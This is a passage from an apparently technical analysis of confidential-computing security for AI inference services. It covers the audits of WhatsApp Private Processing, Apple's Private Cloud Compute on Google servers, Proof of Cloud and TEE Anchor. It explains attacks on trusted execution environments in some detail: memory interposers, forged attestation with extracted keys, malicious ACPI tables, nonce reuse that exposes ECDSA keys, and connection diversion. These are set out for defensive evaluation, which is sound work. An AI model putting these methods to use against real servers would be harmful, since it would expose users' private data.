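Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, keeps the log so that Meta cannot secretly run a special version of the software. Meta releases the logged programs to researchers, sometimes after a delay of about 90 days. As with Apple's software, researchers cannot yet rebuild these programs from source code to see exactly what went into them.

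### What the two audits covered

Meta hired two security companies to examine the service before its launch. *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (Hess, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) reports that six consultants from Trail of Bits spent February 2025 reviewing the design, source code and running machines. They found 28 issues and rated eight as high severity. By the final report in August, Meta had resolved 16, partly resolved four and left eight open.

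A team from NCC Group spent 115 person-days on its own review. *Security and Privacy Assessment* (Bakos Lang, Bottinelli and colleagues, 2025) lists 21 findings, 16 of which Meta fixed.

Hess and colleagues assumed that Meta engineers might have persistent physical access to the servers. But they excluded fault injection and physical eavesdropping on production machines, and they did not try to tamper with any hardware. We can therefore learn a lot from their results about what an insider could do by controlling a server's software or swapping its parts, but little about interposers.

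### Inputs that the measurement left out

WhatsApp's virtual machines read settings from a virtual disk supplied by the host. The measurement, a fingerprint of the machines' initial software, did not cover that disk. One file on the disk set environment variables for a program that ran with full administrator rights. In Linux, one such variable makes a program load extra code, so an insider who controlled the host could have run their own code inside the protected machine and copied every message. The phone would still have received a valid report with the approved fingerprint.

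Meta now accepts only a fixed list of variables from this file. Each value can have at most 50 characters, limited to letters, digits and a few punctuation marks.

The auditors found the same weakness in the tables that tell an operating system what hardware it has. These tables can contain small programs, which the operating system runs as it starts. Hess and colleagues supplied a table describing a fake device and used it to write a value of their choice into a virtual machine's memory. An attacker could have used the method to read messages or keys. Meta replaced the start-up firmware with a version that contains the table's expected fingerprint and checks the table against it. The measurement covers this firmware, so removing the check would change the fingerprint that the phone sees.

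Bakos Lang and colleagues found that a host could also attach extra network cards to a virtual machine, through which private data could leave. Meta fixed this too.

Measuring every input would not work, because some differ from server to server or change often. The virtual disk, for example, held each server's network address and its processor's certificate. Including these would give every server a different fingerprint, and the phone could not compare them all with a single log entry. The virtual machine has to check such inputs itself and treat them as hostile, as Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* advises. Attestation shows the phone only that the approved software is running, so the phone's safety depends on that software checking every unmeasured input properly.

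### A firmware version that nobody verified

The signed report includes the version of the AMD firmware that produced it. WhatsApp's app checked that this version met its minimum but did not verify that it was the real one. An attacker could have broken into a processor running old, flawed firmware and issued reports listing the latest version.

AMD gives each firmware version its own signing key and states the version in that key's certificate, which the firmware cannot alter. Meta fixed the problem by making the app check that the version in the report matches the one in the certificate.

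This does not help with third-generation EPYC processors, because someone who had extracted a processor's underlying secret could sign a forged report with the newest version's key, and the certificate would match. Hess and colleagues therefore recommended using only fourth-generation or later processors, for which nobody had published such an attack at the time.

### Any genuine AMD chip would do

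The app originally accepted a report from any genuine AMD processor, whether or not Meta owned it. Hess and colleagues note that keys extracted from some AMD processors are freely available online, and that AMD still issues certificates for those chips. An insider could have used one of these keys to pose as Private Processing from an ordinary computer inside Meta's network.

A second flaw made this easier. The report did not include the phone's random number, so an attacker could reuse one report indefinitely. Hess and colleagues describe how engineers without access to the protected servers could buy their own AMD machine, run the genuine WhatsApp software on it, attack its memory in private as the BadRAM researchers did, and take the stolen connection key to work. Meta fixed this flaw by adding the random number to the report.

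Meta only partly fixed the problem of chip identity. It now records a processor's identity when it first enrolls the server, so it can detect a later change. It also publishes a fingerprint of each processor's certificate in Cloudflare's log. Meta considers this sufficient for now and plans a stronger method that users can verify. Hess and colleagues disagree that the current method gives full assurance, because enrollment does not show where a processor was beforehand. Outsiders who read the log can't tell whether someone extracted a chip's key before Meta enrolled it.

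Trail of Bits' audit lists this high-severity finding as only partly resolved, so its later statement that Meta had patched all the vulnerabilities that compromised WhatsApp's privacy model is too generous. Bakos Lang and colleagues judged hardware attacks infeasible only as long as the logs include device identities.

Repairs complicate this system because a replacement processor has a new identity, so even an honest repair causes the change that should raise an alarm. A technician who had extracted a chip's key before installing it would have a valid repair ticket to explain the alert. Meta would therefore need to know the part's history as well as its identity.

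The auditors found a similar gap with GPUs. WhatsApp's virtual machines switched on NVIDIA's protected mode but did not verify that the GPU was genuine. A malicious device could have posed as an H100, copied the data and passed it to a real GPU running without protection. The virtual machines now check the GPU's signed statement before the service starts, and Meta accepts only the firmware versions it uses in its data centers.

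### What an interposer could still do

These fixes all concern what the servers prove to the phone. An interposer can attack a server whose proof is entirely correct.

| Attack | Published result on AMD | Effect of the phone's checks |
|---|---|---|
| TEE.fail | Read private signing keys from a confidential virtual machine | They detect nothing, but a key for a single connection is worth little |
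| Battering RAM | Put a back door in a virtual machine that appeared genuine, on servers with DDR4 memory | All of them would probably pass |
| DDRop | Made a virtual machine keep using old data | They detect nothing, but nobody has forged an AMD report this way |

Meta uses new keys for each connection, which is a good defense against the kind of key theft in TEE.fail. A thief would have to extract the key while the phone was still connecting, and the published attack took far longer than that. But the messages also pass through the memory modules. New connection keys would not prevent an eavesdropper from reconstructing a conversation from repeated patterns in that data, though nobody has shown that this can be done.

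Battering RAM is more serious for a service that relies on attestation. A virtual machine with a back door could create its own connection keys and include the phone's random number in its attestation report. The report would come from an enrolled processor and contain the logged fingerprint, so it would pass the phone's checks.

Restoring old data could also expose a private key. Hess and colleagues describe an attacker who attaches a memory device through an expansion slot and restores an old copy of the data from which Linux generates random numbers. The virtual machine might then sign two messages with the same one-time number. In the simplified ECDSA example used for WireTap, the private key was 7, the one-time number was 54 and r was 15. Messages with fingerprints 3 and 57 would have signatures 2 and 3. Anyone could divide the difference between the fingerprints, 54, by the difference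 between the signatures, 1, to get the one-time number, and then calculate the private key. Some signing software guards against this by mixing the message into the one-time number. DDRop might cause a similar repeat by blocking the write that updates the random data, though its researchers did not demonstrate this.

AMD has a setting that forbids such memory devices, and Hess and colleagues recommended requiring it. They also wanted the app to check the bit that shows whether AMD's test for BadRAM has passed. Meta replied that its operating system did not yet support most of the recommended settings and that it was working with vendors to add them, but it did not mention the BadRAM bit.

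Meta monitors its hosts for new processes, changes to the operating system's core, SSH logins and PCI devices. A board under a memory module is not a PCI device, so the monitoring would have to catch the software that drives the attack. That might work against a technician who borrowed a colleague's login, but would be much less reliable against someone who also controlled the monitoring.

An attacker with physical access could also try to tap the links between GPUs. Meta acknowledges that NVLink is unencrypted when a feature needs several H100 GPUs, and it relies partly on the link's high speed and the lack of commercially available tapping equipment. Tapping NVLink would be harder than fitting a board into a memory slot, but companies made a similar argument about the memory bus before the WireTap and TEE.fail attacks.

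### Meta's answer and its critics

Meta concedes that defending against physical access adds "significant complexity and attack surface." Its defense combines memory encryption, standard data-center security and measures that stop an attacker from choosing a victim.

Meta overstates the protection that memory encryption provides. In the October 2026 version of its overview, it describes memory as encrypted "such that DRAM cannot be inspected," a year after TEE.fail showed otherwise. The overview's section on AMD's exclusions also doesn't mention that they cover interposers. The example Meta gives there is a software attack on the processor's cache.

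The limits on targeting are more useful. Like Apple, Meta uses anonymous tokens and an outside relay, run by Fastly, so an insider who had tapped one server would see only the requests that happened to reach it.

Hess and colleagues found that an engineer who controlled routing could improve those odds by sending a whole region's requests to one data center and running fewer servers there. In the example used for Apple, a user who sent 20 requests a day had a 0.2% daily chance of reaching the one compromised server among 10,000. With only 50 servers, the chance would be 33%. The engineer could then look for the user's requests by comparing when the phone fetched a token with when a token was first used. Meta replied that such timing attacks would be difficult once many people used the service, which is probably true in a large region and less so in a small one.

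The protection has also become weaker for some features. Once the relay has helped select a server, the phone may now send messages to it directly, which may let Meta see the user's network address. Meta says it makes up for this by choosing servers at random, limiting retries and setting a minimum number of servers to choose from. These measures would make it hard for an insider to steer a known person to a tapped server, but the insider could still learn afterward whose messages had reached it.

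Critics mainly object to what Meta has led users to expect. *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* (2025), a news article about TEE.fail, lists Meta among companies that promote TEEs as protection against people with physical access. Meta took that wording from an industry group's definition, and Meta's current overview adds that guarantees vary with each vendor's threat model. The ACLU worries that Meta itself could be forced to extract a key from one of its servers, which Meta's controls on its staff would not prevent.

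Meta also offers researchers smaller rewards for reporting insider attacks. Under the terms in its *WhatsApp Private Processing*, an attack that an outsider could carry out can earn up to $300,000, but one that needs an insider can earn no more than $50,000. The difference is understandable because outsiders are far more numerous, but it gives researchers less reason to study attacks by the insiders whom the system was built to keep out.

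Hess and colleagues suggested physical measures to make an interposer harder to install. Security staff would inspect each new server, watch its installation and seal it in a locked enclosure. Each server would keep the key to its Meta certificate only in working memory, and a switch would cut the power if anyone opened the enclosure. The server would then lose the key and could not rejoin the service until staff had investigated and certified it again. This would be much cheaper than an enclosure like that of IBM's card, and every repair would trigger an inspection. Meta's October 2026 overview does not list seals or power switches among its measures against physical attacks.

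## Proving which machine and which building: Apple's hardware ledger, Proof of Cloud and TEE Anchor

WhatsApp's app originally trusted any genuine AMD processor, wherever it was. Attestation in general has this weakness, because a valid statement shows that a genuine chip signed it but not who has the chip. Customers would be much safer from interposers if they knew the server was in a guarded building. Apple, the blockchain company Flashbots and the Japanese company Acompany have each designed a way to provide evidence of this.

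### Reaching a genuine server that is the wrong one

When a browser connects to a bank, it uses TLS, the protocol that encrypts most web traffic, and checks a certificate showing that the server belongs to the bank. Some confidential computing services replace that certificate with an attestation statement. The client can then verify what software the server runs, but not whose server it is.

Suppose a hospital sends patient records to a confidential virtual machine in Frankfurt. An attacker who can redirect network traffic runs the same software on a TDX server at home and routes the hospital's connection to it. The home server passes every check because it runs the approved software on a genuine Intel processor. The attacker can then take as long as needed to tap its memory.

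This is a diversion attack. Sardar, Moustafa and Aura (2026) found it in Intel's RA-TLS protocol and in a draft internet standard, and warn in *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* that one compromised TEE anywhere in the world could break the security of all such connections. Slides from the software conference FOSDEM (2026) trace the problem to the lack of an ordinary server certificate and to an attestation that does not measure the server's network name.

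Sardar and other colleagues reported a related flaw, CVE-2026-33697, that allows a relay attack on Cocos AI. Servers in this confidential computing system send their attestation statement while the connection is still being set up. According to *CVE-2026-33697 Detail* in the US National Vulnerability Database, the statement covers a temporary key but not the connection itself. An attacker who extracts the key can sit between the client and the server, pass on the genuine statement and receive what the client sends.

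The entry lists physical access to the server and side-channel attacks as ways to extract the key. The flaw scored 7.5 out of 10, while WireTap and TEE.fail, which also steal keys through physical access, received no CVE.

*Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* (Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues, 2026) lists Meta's AI service among the systems still vulnerable in September 2026. The service appears to be Private Processing, because Sardar says Trail of Bits reviewed it without finding the flaw. Meta's statements now cover the phone's random number and the connection's public key, a combination that Sardar and Dubeyko's team proved insufficient. The practical risk is probably small as long as each connection has a new key, because an attacker would have to extract the key while the phone was connecting. The risk would be larger if a fault in the random number generator made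 the keys predictable.

Their remedy is to send the attestation once the connection is established and tie it to a secret that only the two ends share. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) proposes another design that ties the attestation to the current connection and keeps the ordinary certificate as a separate check. Both designs make it harder to connect a client to the wrong machine. But a certificate shows who runs a service, not who can open the server, and a dishonest operator can have a valid one.

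### Apple's ledger of Google's machines

Apple faced this problem when it moved part of its AI service into another company's buildings. MacRumors' *Apple's Private AI Will Run on Google's Servers* (2026) reports that Apple announced on June 8, 2026 that Private Cloud Compute would also run on Google Cloud. The Google servers handle the most demanding requests, such as complex reasoning and tasks that require the model to use other software. They use Intel processors with TDX, NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs in protected mode, and Google's Titan chip, which helps verify that a server started with genuine software.

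Apple's own servers have memory inside the chip package and go through factory imaging and a signing ceremony. The Google servers use processors from a line that TEE.fail and DDRop attacked, and presumably have ordinary memory slots. Apple added three protections to compensate.

Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes a "cryptographically verifiable, append-only ledger" of all the Google Cloud hardware in the service, kept to reduce the risk of supply-chain attacks. Apple does not explain how the ledger is built, but such ledgers usually store a fingerprint of the existing records in each new one. If someone altered the entry for server 500, its fingerprint would no longer match the one stored with server 501. Updating that stored fingerprint would change every later one, so anyone who had saved the latest fingerprint could detect the change.

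An attacker therefore can't quietly add a server or rewrite its history. But the ledger contains only what Apple entered, so if a server already had an interposer when Apple recorded it, the ledger would preserve a record of a compromised machine. Apple also did not say in its announcement whether a phone looks up the server in the ledger before sending a request. If it does not, the ledger would help auditors find an unlisted machine afterward but would not stop one from receiving data.

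InfoQ's *Apple Extends Private Cloud Compute to Google Cloud for the First Time* (2026) says Apple's hardware ledger tracks every physical component independently of Google's attestation. Apple says only that the ledger covers all the hardware in the fleet, which could mean whole servers rather than individual components.

**Two roots of trust.** For components that could leak user data if compromised, Apple requires software attestation to rest on at least two roots of trust from independent vendors. A root of trust is a chip or key that the rest of the evidence depends on. Someone with a stolen Intel provisioning key could forge a TDX statement but would still lack the other vendor's statement.

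Signed statements from two chips are useful only if both chips are in the same machine. TEE.fail passed a check that required statements from both Intel and NVIDIA chips by forging the Intel statement and getting the NVIDIA one from another computer. Apple could prevent this by recording which chips are in each server and rejecting any other pairing, but its announcement does not describe such a check.

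The requirement also protects less against Google than against an outsider. If the two roots for a component were Intel's and Google's, Google would control one and have the physical access needed to attack the other. InfoQ quotes Jonathan Sandhu, a systems architect, who asked what would happen if a government made a demand on Google that Apple would have resisted. Apple keeps control over which software its devices accept, so a government could not simply order Google to install a different version, but it could order Google to open a server.

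**The host's software.** An ordinary TDX statement leaves out the host's operating system. Apple counts the host among the software that has to be trustworthy, along with the firmware, the virtual machine and the application. Outsiders must be able to inspect all of it, and none of it may give anyone privileged access. *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* (Patil and Lagar-Cavilla, 2026) reports that Google and Apple built an open-source host system for this purpose.

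Outsiders should be able to confirm that the host has no login. An altered hypervisor should also fail Apple's checks, so a technician who fitted an interposer would lack the software to use it.

At the Confidential Computing Summit later in June, Ivan Krstić, who leads security engineering at Apple, ranked cloud AI services on four levels, according to Converge Digest's *Apple Extends Private Cloud Compute Beyond Apple Data Centers* (2026). Level 0 relies on company policy, level 1 adds measured startup and tamper-resistant logs, and level 2 adds public verification and measures that stop an operator from targeting one user. Level 3 adds defenses against sophisticated side-channel attacks and compromised hardware supplies. The scale is useful for comparing services, though Apple designed it and put its own service at the top.

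Apple also keeps attested keys in a separate confidential virtual machine with no outside inputs, which protects them from an attack that arrives in a user's request. This separation would protect them less against an interposer if that virtual machine ran on the same server, because its encrypted data would pass through the same memory modules.

InfoQ overstates the result when it calls it cryptographic proof that no operator, including Google, can access the data at any point. DDRop, disclosed three months after Apple announced the service, showed that an up-to-date TDX system could sign a false measurement. Apple said in its announcement that it would phase in the full set of protections over the summer, and it promised more technical detail in an update to its PCC Security Guide later in 2026.

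Independent testing should be easier than on Apple's own servers, because anyone can buy the processors. Apple also plans to give researchers access to live servers in a research mode.

### Proof of Cloud: the provider vouches for the building

Apple can keep its own inventory because it has a contract with Google. Most people who use a service on someone else's cloud have no such arrangement. A bank's customer, for example, may not even know which cloud company the bank uses.

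Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, several of whom work at Flashbots, propose in *Proof of Cloud* (2025) that the cloud provider vouch for the server in a form anyone can check. Their method, data center execution assurance (DCEA), links an Intel attestation to evidence from the server's Trusted Platform Module (TPM).

In the stronger version, the customer rents a whole physical server, and the verifier trusts none of the software beneath the confidential virtual machine. Each link in the evidence then depends on a different signature or record.

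| What the verifier wants to know | What supports it |
|---|---|
| The server's TPM belongs to the provider | A certificate that the provider issued for that TPM |
| The host started with approved software | A record in the TPM, which the Intel processor writes as the hypervisor launches |
| The virtual TPM belongs to that host | Its signing key works only while the record matches, and the physical TPM signs the key's fingerprint |
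| The confidential virtual machine runs on that host | The virtual machine puts the same fingerprint in its Intel-signed statement |

A virtual TPM is software that gives each virtual machine its own imitation of a TPM chip. The verifier also compares the start-up measurements in the virtual TPM with those in the Intel statement. A match alone is weak evidence that both came from the same server, because two servers with identical software produce identical measurements. The key's fingerprint links the two sets of evidence.

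An attacker could try to cheat by running the virtual machine at home and forwarding its TPM requests to an honest server in the cloud, so that the home machine appears to have the provider's certificate. Rezabek and colleagues call this a mix-and-match attack. The approved host software on the cloud server presumably won't serve a virtual machine running somewhere else, and if the attacker changes that software to forward the requests, the record in the TPM changes and the signing key stops working.

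The formal proof assumes that nobody can forge the hardware's signatures, but TEE.fail forged them. A thief with a stolen Intel key could presumably rent an honest cloud server, request its evidence as any customer would, keep the TPM's part and replace the Intel part with a forgery. The thief could write anything into the forgery, including the right fingerprint. To detect this, the verifier would have to notice that the Intel key came from a processor the provider does not own.

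In the more common arrangement, the provider also runs the host and the virtual TPM, so the evidence depends on the provider's honesty. Rezabek and colleagues justify this trust by arguing that a cloud company that tampered with its own servers would lose far more in reputation and future revenue than it could gain. This argument is persuasive for the company as a whole but not for a technician, who may have much less to lose and could be paid by someone else.

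The check takes about 0.6 seconds. On Google Cloud, the virtual TPM took about 0.3 seconds to produce its signed record, the TDX statement took 0.05 seconds, and comparing the two took another 0.2 seconds. A physical TPM took about 0.55 seconds for its part of the check. These delays hardly matter if the check runs once per session. Availability was a bigger obstacle, because Google was the only provider in the survey that offered everything both versions needed.

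### Looking up the processor in a list

Google has since introduced a simpler check, which also catches the stolen-key forgery. Every Intel attestation comes with an Intel-signed certificate that identifies the processor, so a thief cannot change the identity attached to a stolen key. Google's *TDX CVM attestation and provenance* explains how to look up the processor's identity in a public registry of Google's confidential servers. The registry returns the server's zone and the date when Google last provisioned its attestation certificates.

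A statement from a tapped server in someone's basement would have no entry. Google also writes each virtual machine's project, zone and instance number into its TDX statement, so a customer can check that the statement came from a particular virtual machine. This helps protect against diversion to another machine running the same software.

Flashbots has added the registry check to its own verification software, but it would prefer Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements because any hosting company could use them. With these endorsements, the owner of a server signs a certificate for that machine's identifier.

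Proof of Cloud is also the name of an alliance that keeps a shared registry of processors and the buildings they are in. According to zkVerify (2025), one of the participants, members check machines through audits and visits, and several must sign each entry, so no company can add a server alone. *TEE Anchor* describes this as costly, since enrollment may involve witnesses on site, radio tags that reveal tampering, and a majority vote. Unlike a signature, though, an eyewitness provides evidence that someone has seen the machine.

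### TEE Anchor: an organization endorses its own machines

*TEE Anchor* proposes a scheme similar to Intel's ownership certificates, but one that would also work with AMD and Arm processors. An organization that controls its own building, such as a bank, becomes its own certificate authority and signs a certificate for each of its servers.

To enroll a server, the administrator extracts the processor's unique identifier from evidence that the processor's maker signed. The organization then publishes a signed certificate containing that identifier. A customer who later connects first checks the server's ordinary attestation, then checks the organization's signature and compares the identifiers in the attestation and the certificate. If they differ, the organization did not endorse that server.

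The design uses the processor's identifier because attestation keys change with every security update, so relying on them would require the organization to issue new certificates each time. If a server is sold or compromised, the organization adds the server's certificate to a revocation list and doesn't have to persuade Intel or AMD to cancel anything, which can take time.

AMD already offers cloud companies a comparable option, a signing key that identifies the provider instead of the individual chip. Ordinary businesses apparently cannot get one, and the key works only with SEV-SNP.

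The prototype added very little delay. The figures below are averages of at least 200 runs each.

| Operation | Time |
|---|---|
| Extra check on a TDX statement | 5.2 milliseconds, or 36% more than ordinary verification |
| Extra check on an SGX statement, using Microsoft's verification service | 5.5 milliseconds, or 4.5% more |
| Enrolling a server | 5.7 to 7.1 milliseconds |
| Checking the revocation list | Under 1 millisecond more |

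At that speed, an organization could sign certificates for 12,500 servers in about 90 seconds. The measurements do not include the harder work of establishing, before signing, that each machine is in the organization's building and that nobody has tampered with it.

The threat model excludes anyone with physical access to the organization's own machines and makes the organization responsible for its guards and suppliers. This is reasonable for outside attackers, but it leaves enrollment exposed to insiders. For Intel servers, the prototype checks only the certificate that Intel issued for the processor, on the assumption that the administrator collected it from a server on site. A dishonest employee could submit the certificate of a processor kept at home, and the organization would endorse it.

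### Repairs, moves and technicians inside the building

All these methods connect a server to a building at one moment, usually enrollment, before any later repairs or moves. The table shows how Apple's ledger, DCEA and TEE Anchor would handle those changes. Apple has not published its repair rules, so the table's entries for Apple on repairs and moves are inferences.

| | Apple's ledger | DCEA | TEE Anchor |
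|---|---|---|---|
| Whom the user trusts about the location | Apple's records and Google's site security | The cloud provider | The organization that owns the server |
| Evidence about the host's software | Yes | Yes, if the customer rents the whole server | None |
| A new memory module | A new entry only if Apple records modules | No change | No change |
| A new processor | Probably a new entry | No change to the provider's certificate, which belongs to the TPM | A new certificate, and the old one should be revoked |
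| The server leaves the building | Depends on Apple recording the removal | Evidence stays valid until the provider cancels the certificate | Evidence stays valid until the organization revokes the certificate |

Installing a new memory module changes none of the identifiers that DCEA and TEE Anchor check, so neither would detect an interposer fitted along with it. Even if Apple's ledger lists every module by serial number, it would not reveal an interposer under a genuine module, because the serial number would stay the same.

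Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach (2026) acknowledge in *Mind the Gap* that Proof of Cloud describes a machine's ownership at one point in time. A dishonest operator could move an endorsed server out of its building, and it would keep producing valid evidence until the endorsement expired or the provider updated its inventory. The paper lists this as an open challenge for both DCEA and Intel's certificates.

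Short validity periods offer limited protection. If certificates last 90 days and a server disappears at a random time, its certificate stays valid for 45 days on average unless someone revokes it. A daily revocation list cuts that to a day at most, if someone notices the server is missing. A day would still be enough time to steal a key with TEE.fail's method.

A technician might need to take only the processor. During a repair, the technician could remove it, put it in a tapped server elsewhere, extract its key and return it before anyone counted the parts. The processor's identity would still be on the approved list, so statements forged anywhere with the stolen key would pass TEE Anchor's check and Google's registry check. Apple's requirement for a second root of trust would be the better defense, because the technician would have stolen only one of the keys.

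An operator can reduce this risk by treating any processor removed from its socket as lost, revoking its certificate and resetting the processor before enrolling it again. *TEE Anchor* suggests such a reset for new servers, using a facility that Intel provides, and leaves identifiers that change on reset to future work. Intel's ownership certificates already use an identifier that a factory reset replaces.

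The proposals' defenses against a technician who leaves an interposer in an approved server differ mainly in what they reveal about the host. Apple's design and the stronger version of DCEA let outsiders check that the host runs approved software, and the published interposer attacks could not have worked on such a host. TEE Anchor provides no such evidence. A bank using it would have to lock down its hosts separately, and its customers would have to trust that it had done so.

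*TEE Anchor* also argues that its certificates make redirected connections harmless, because an attacker can redirect them only to another machine in the same organization, where physical attacks are impossible. That reasoning fails if a technician has tapped one of those machines. Someone who could redirect traffic inside the organization's network could then send every customer to the tapped server, and each customer would see a valid certificate.
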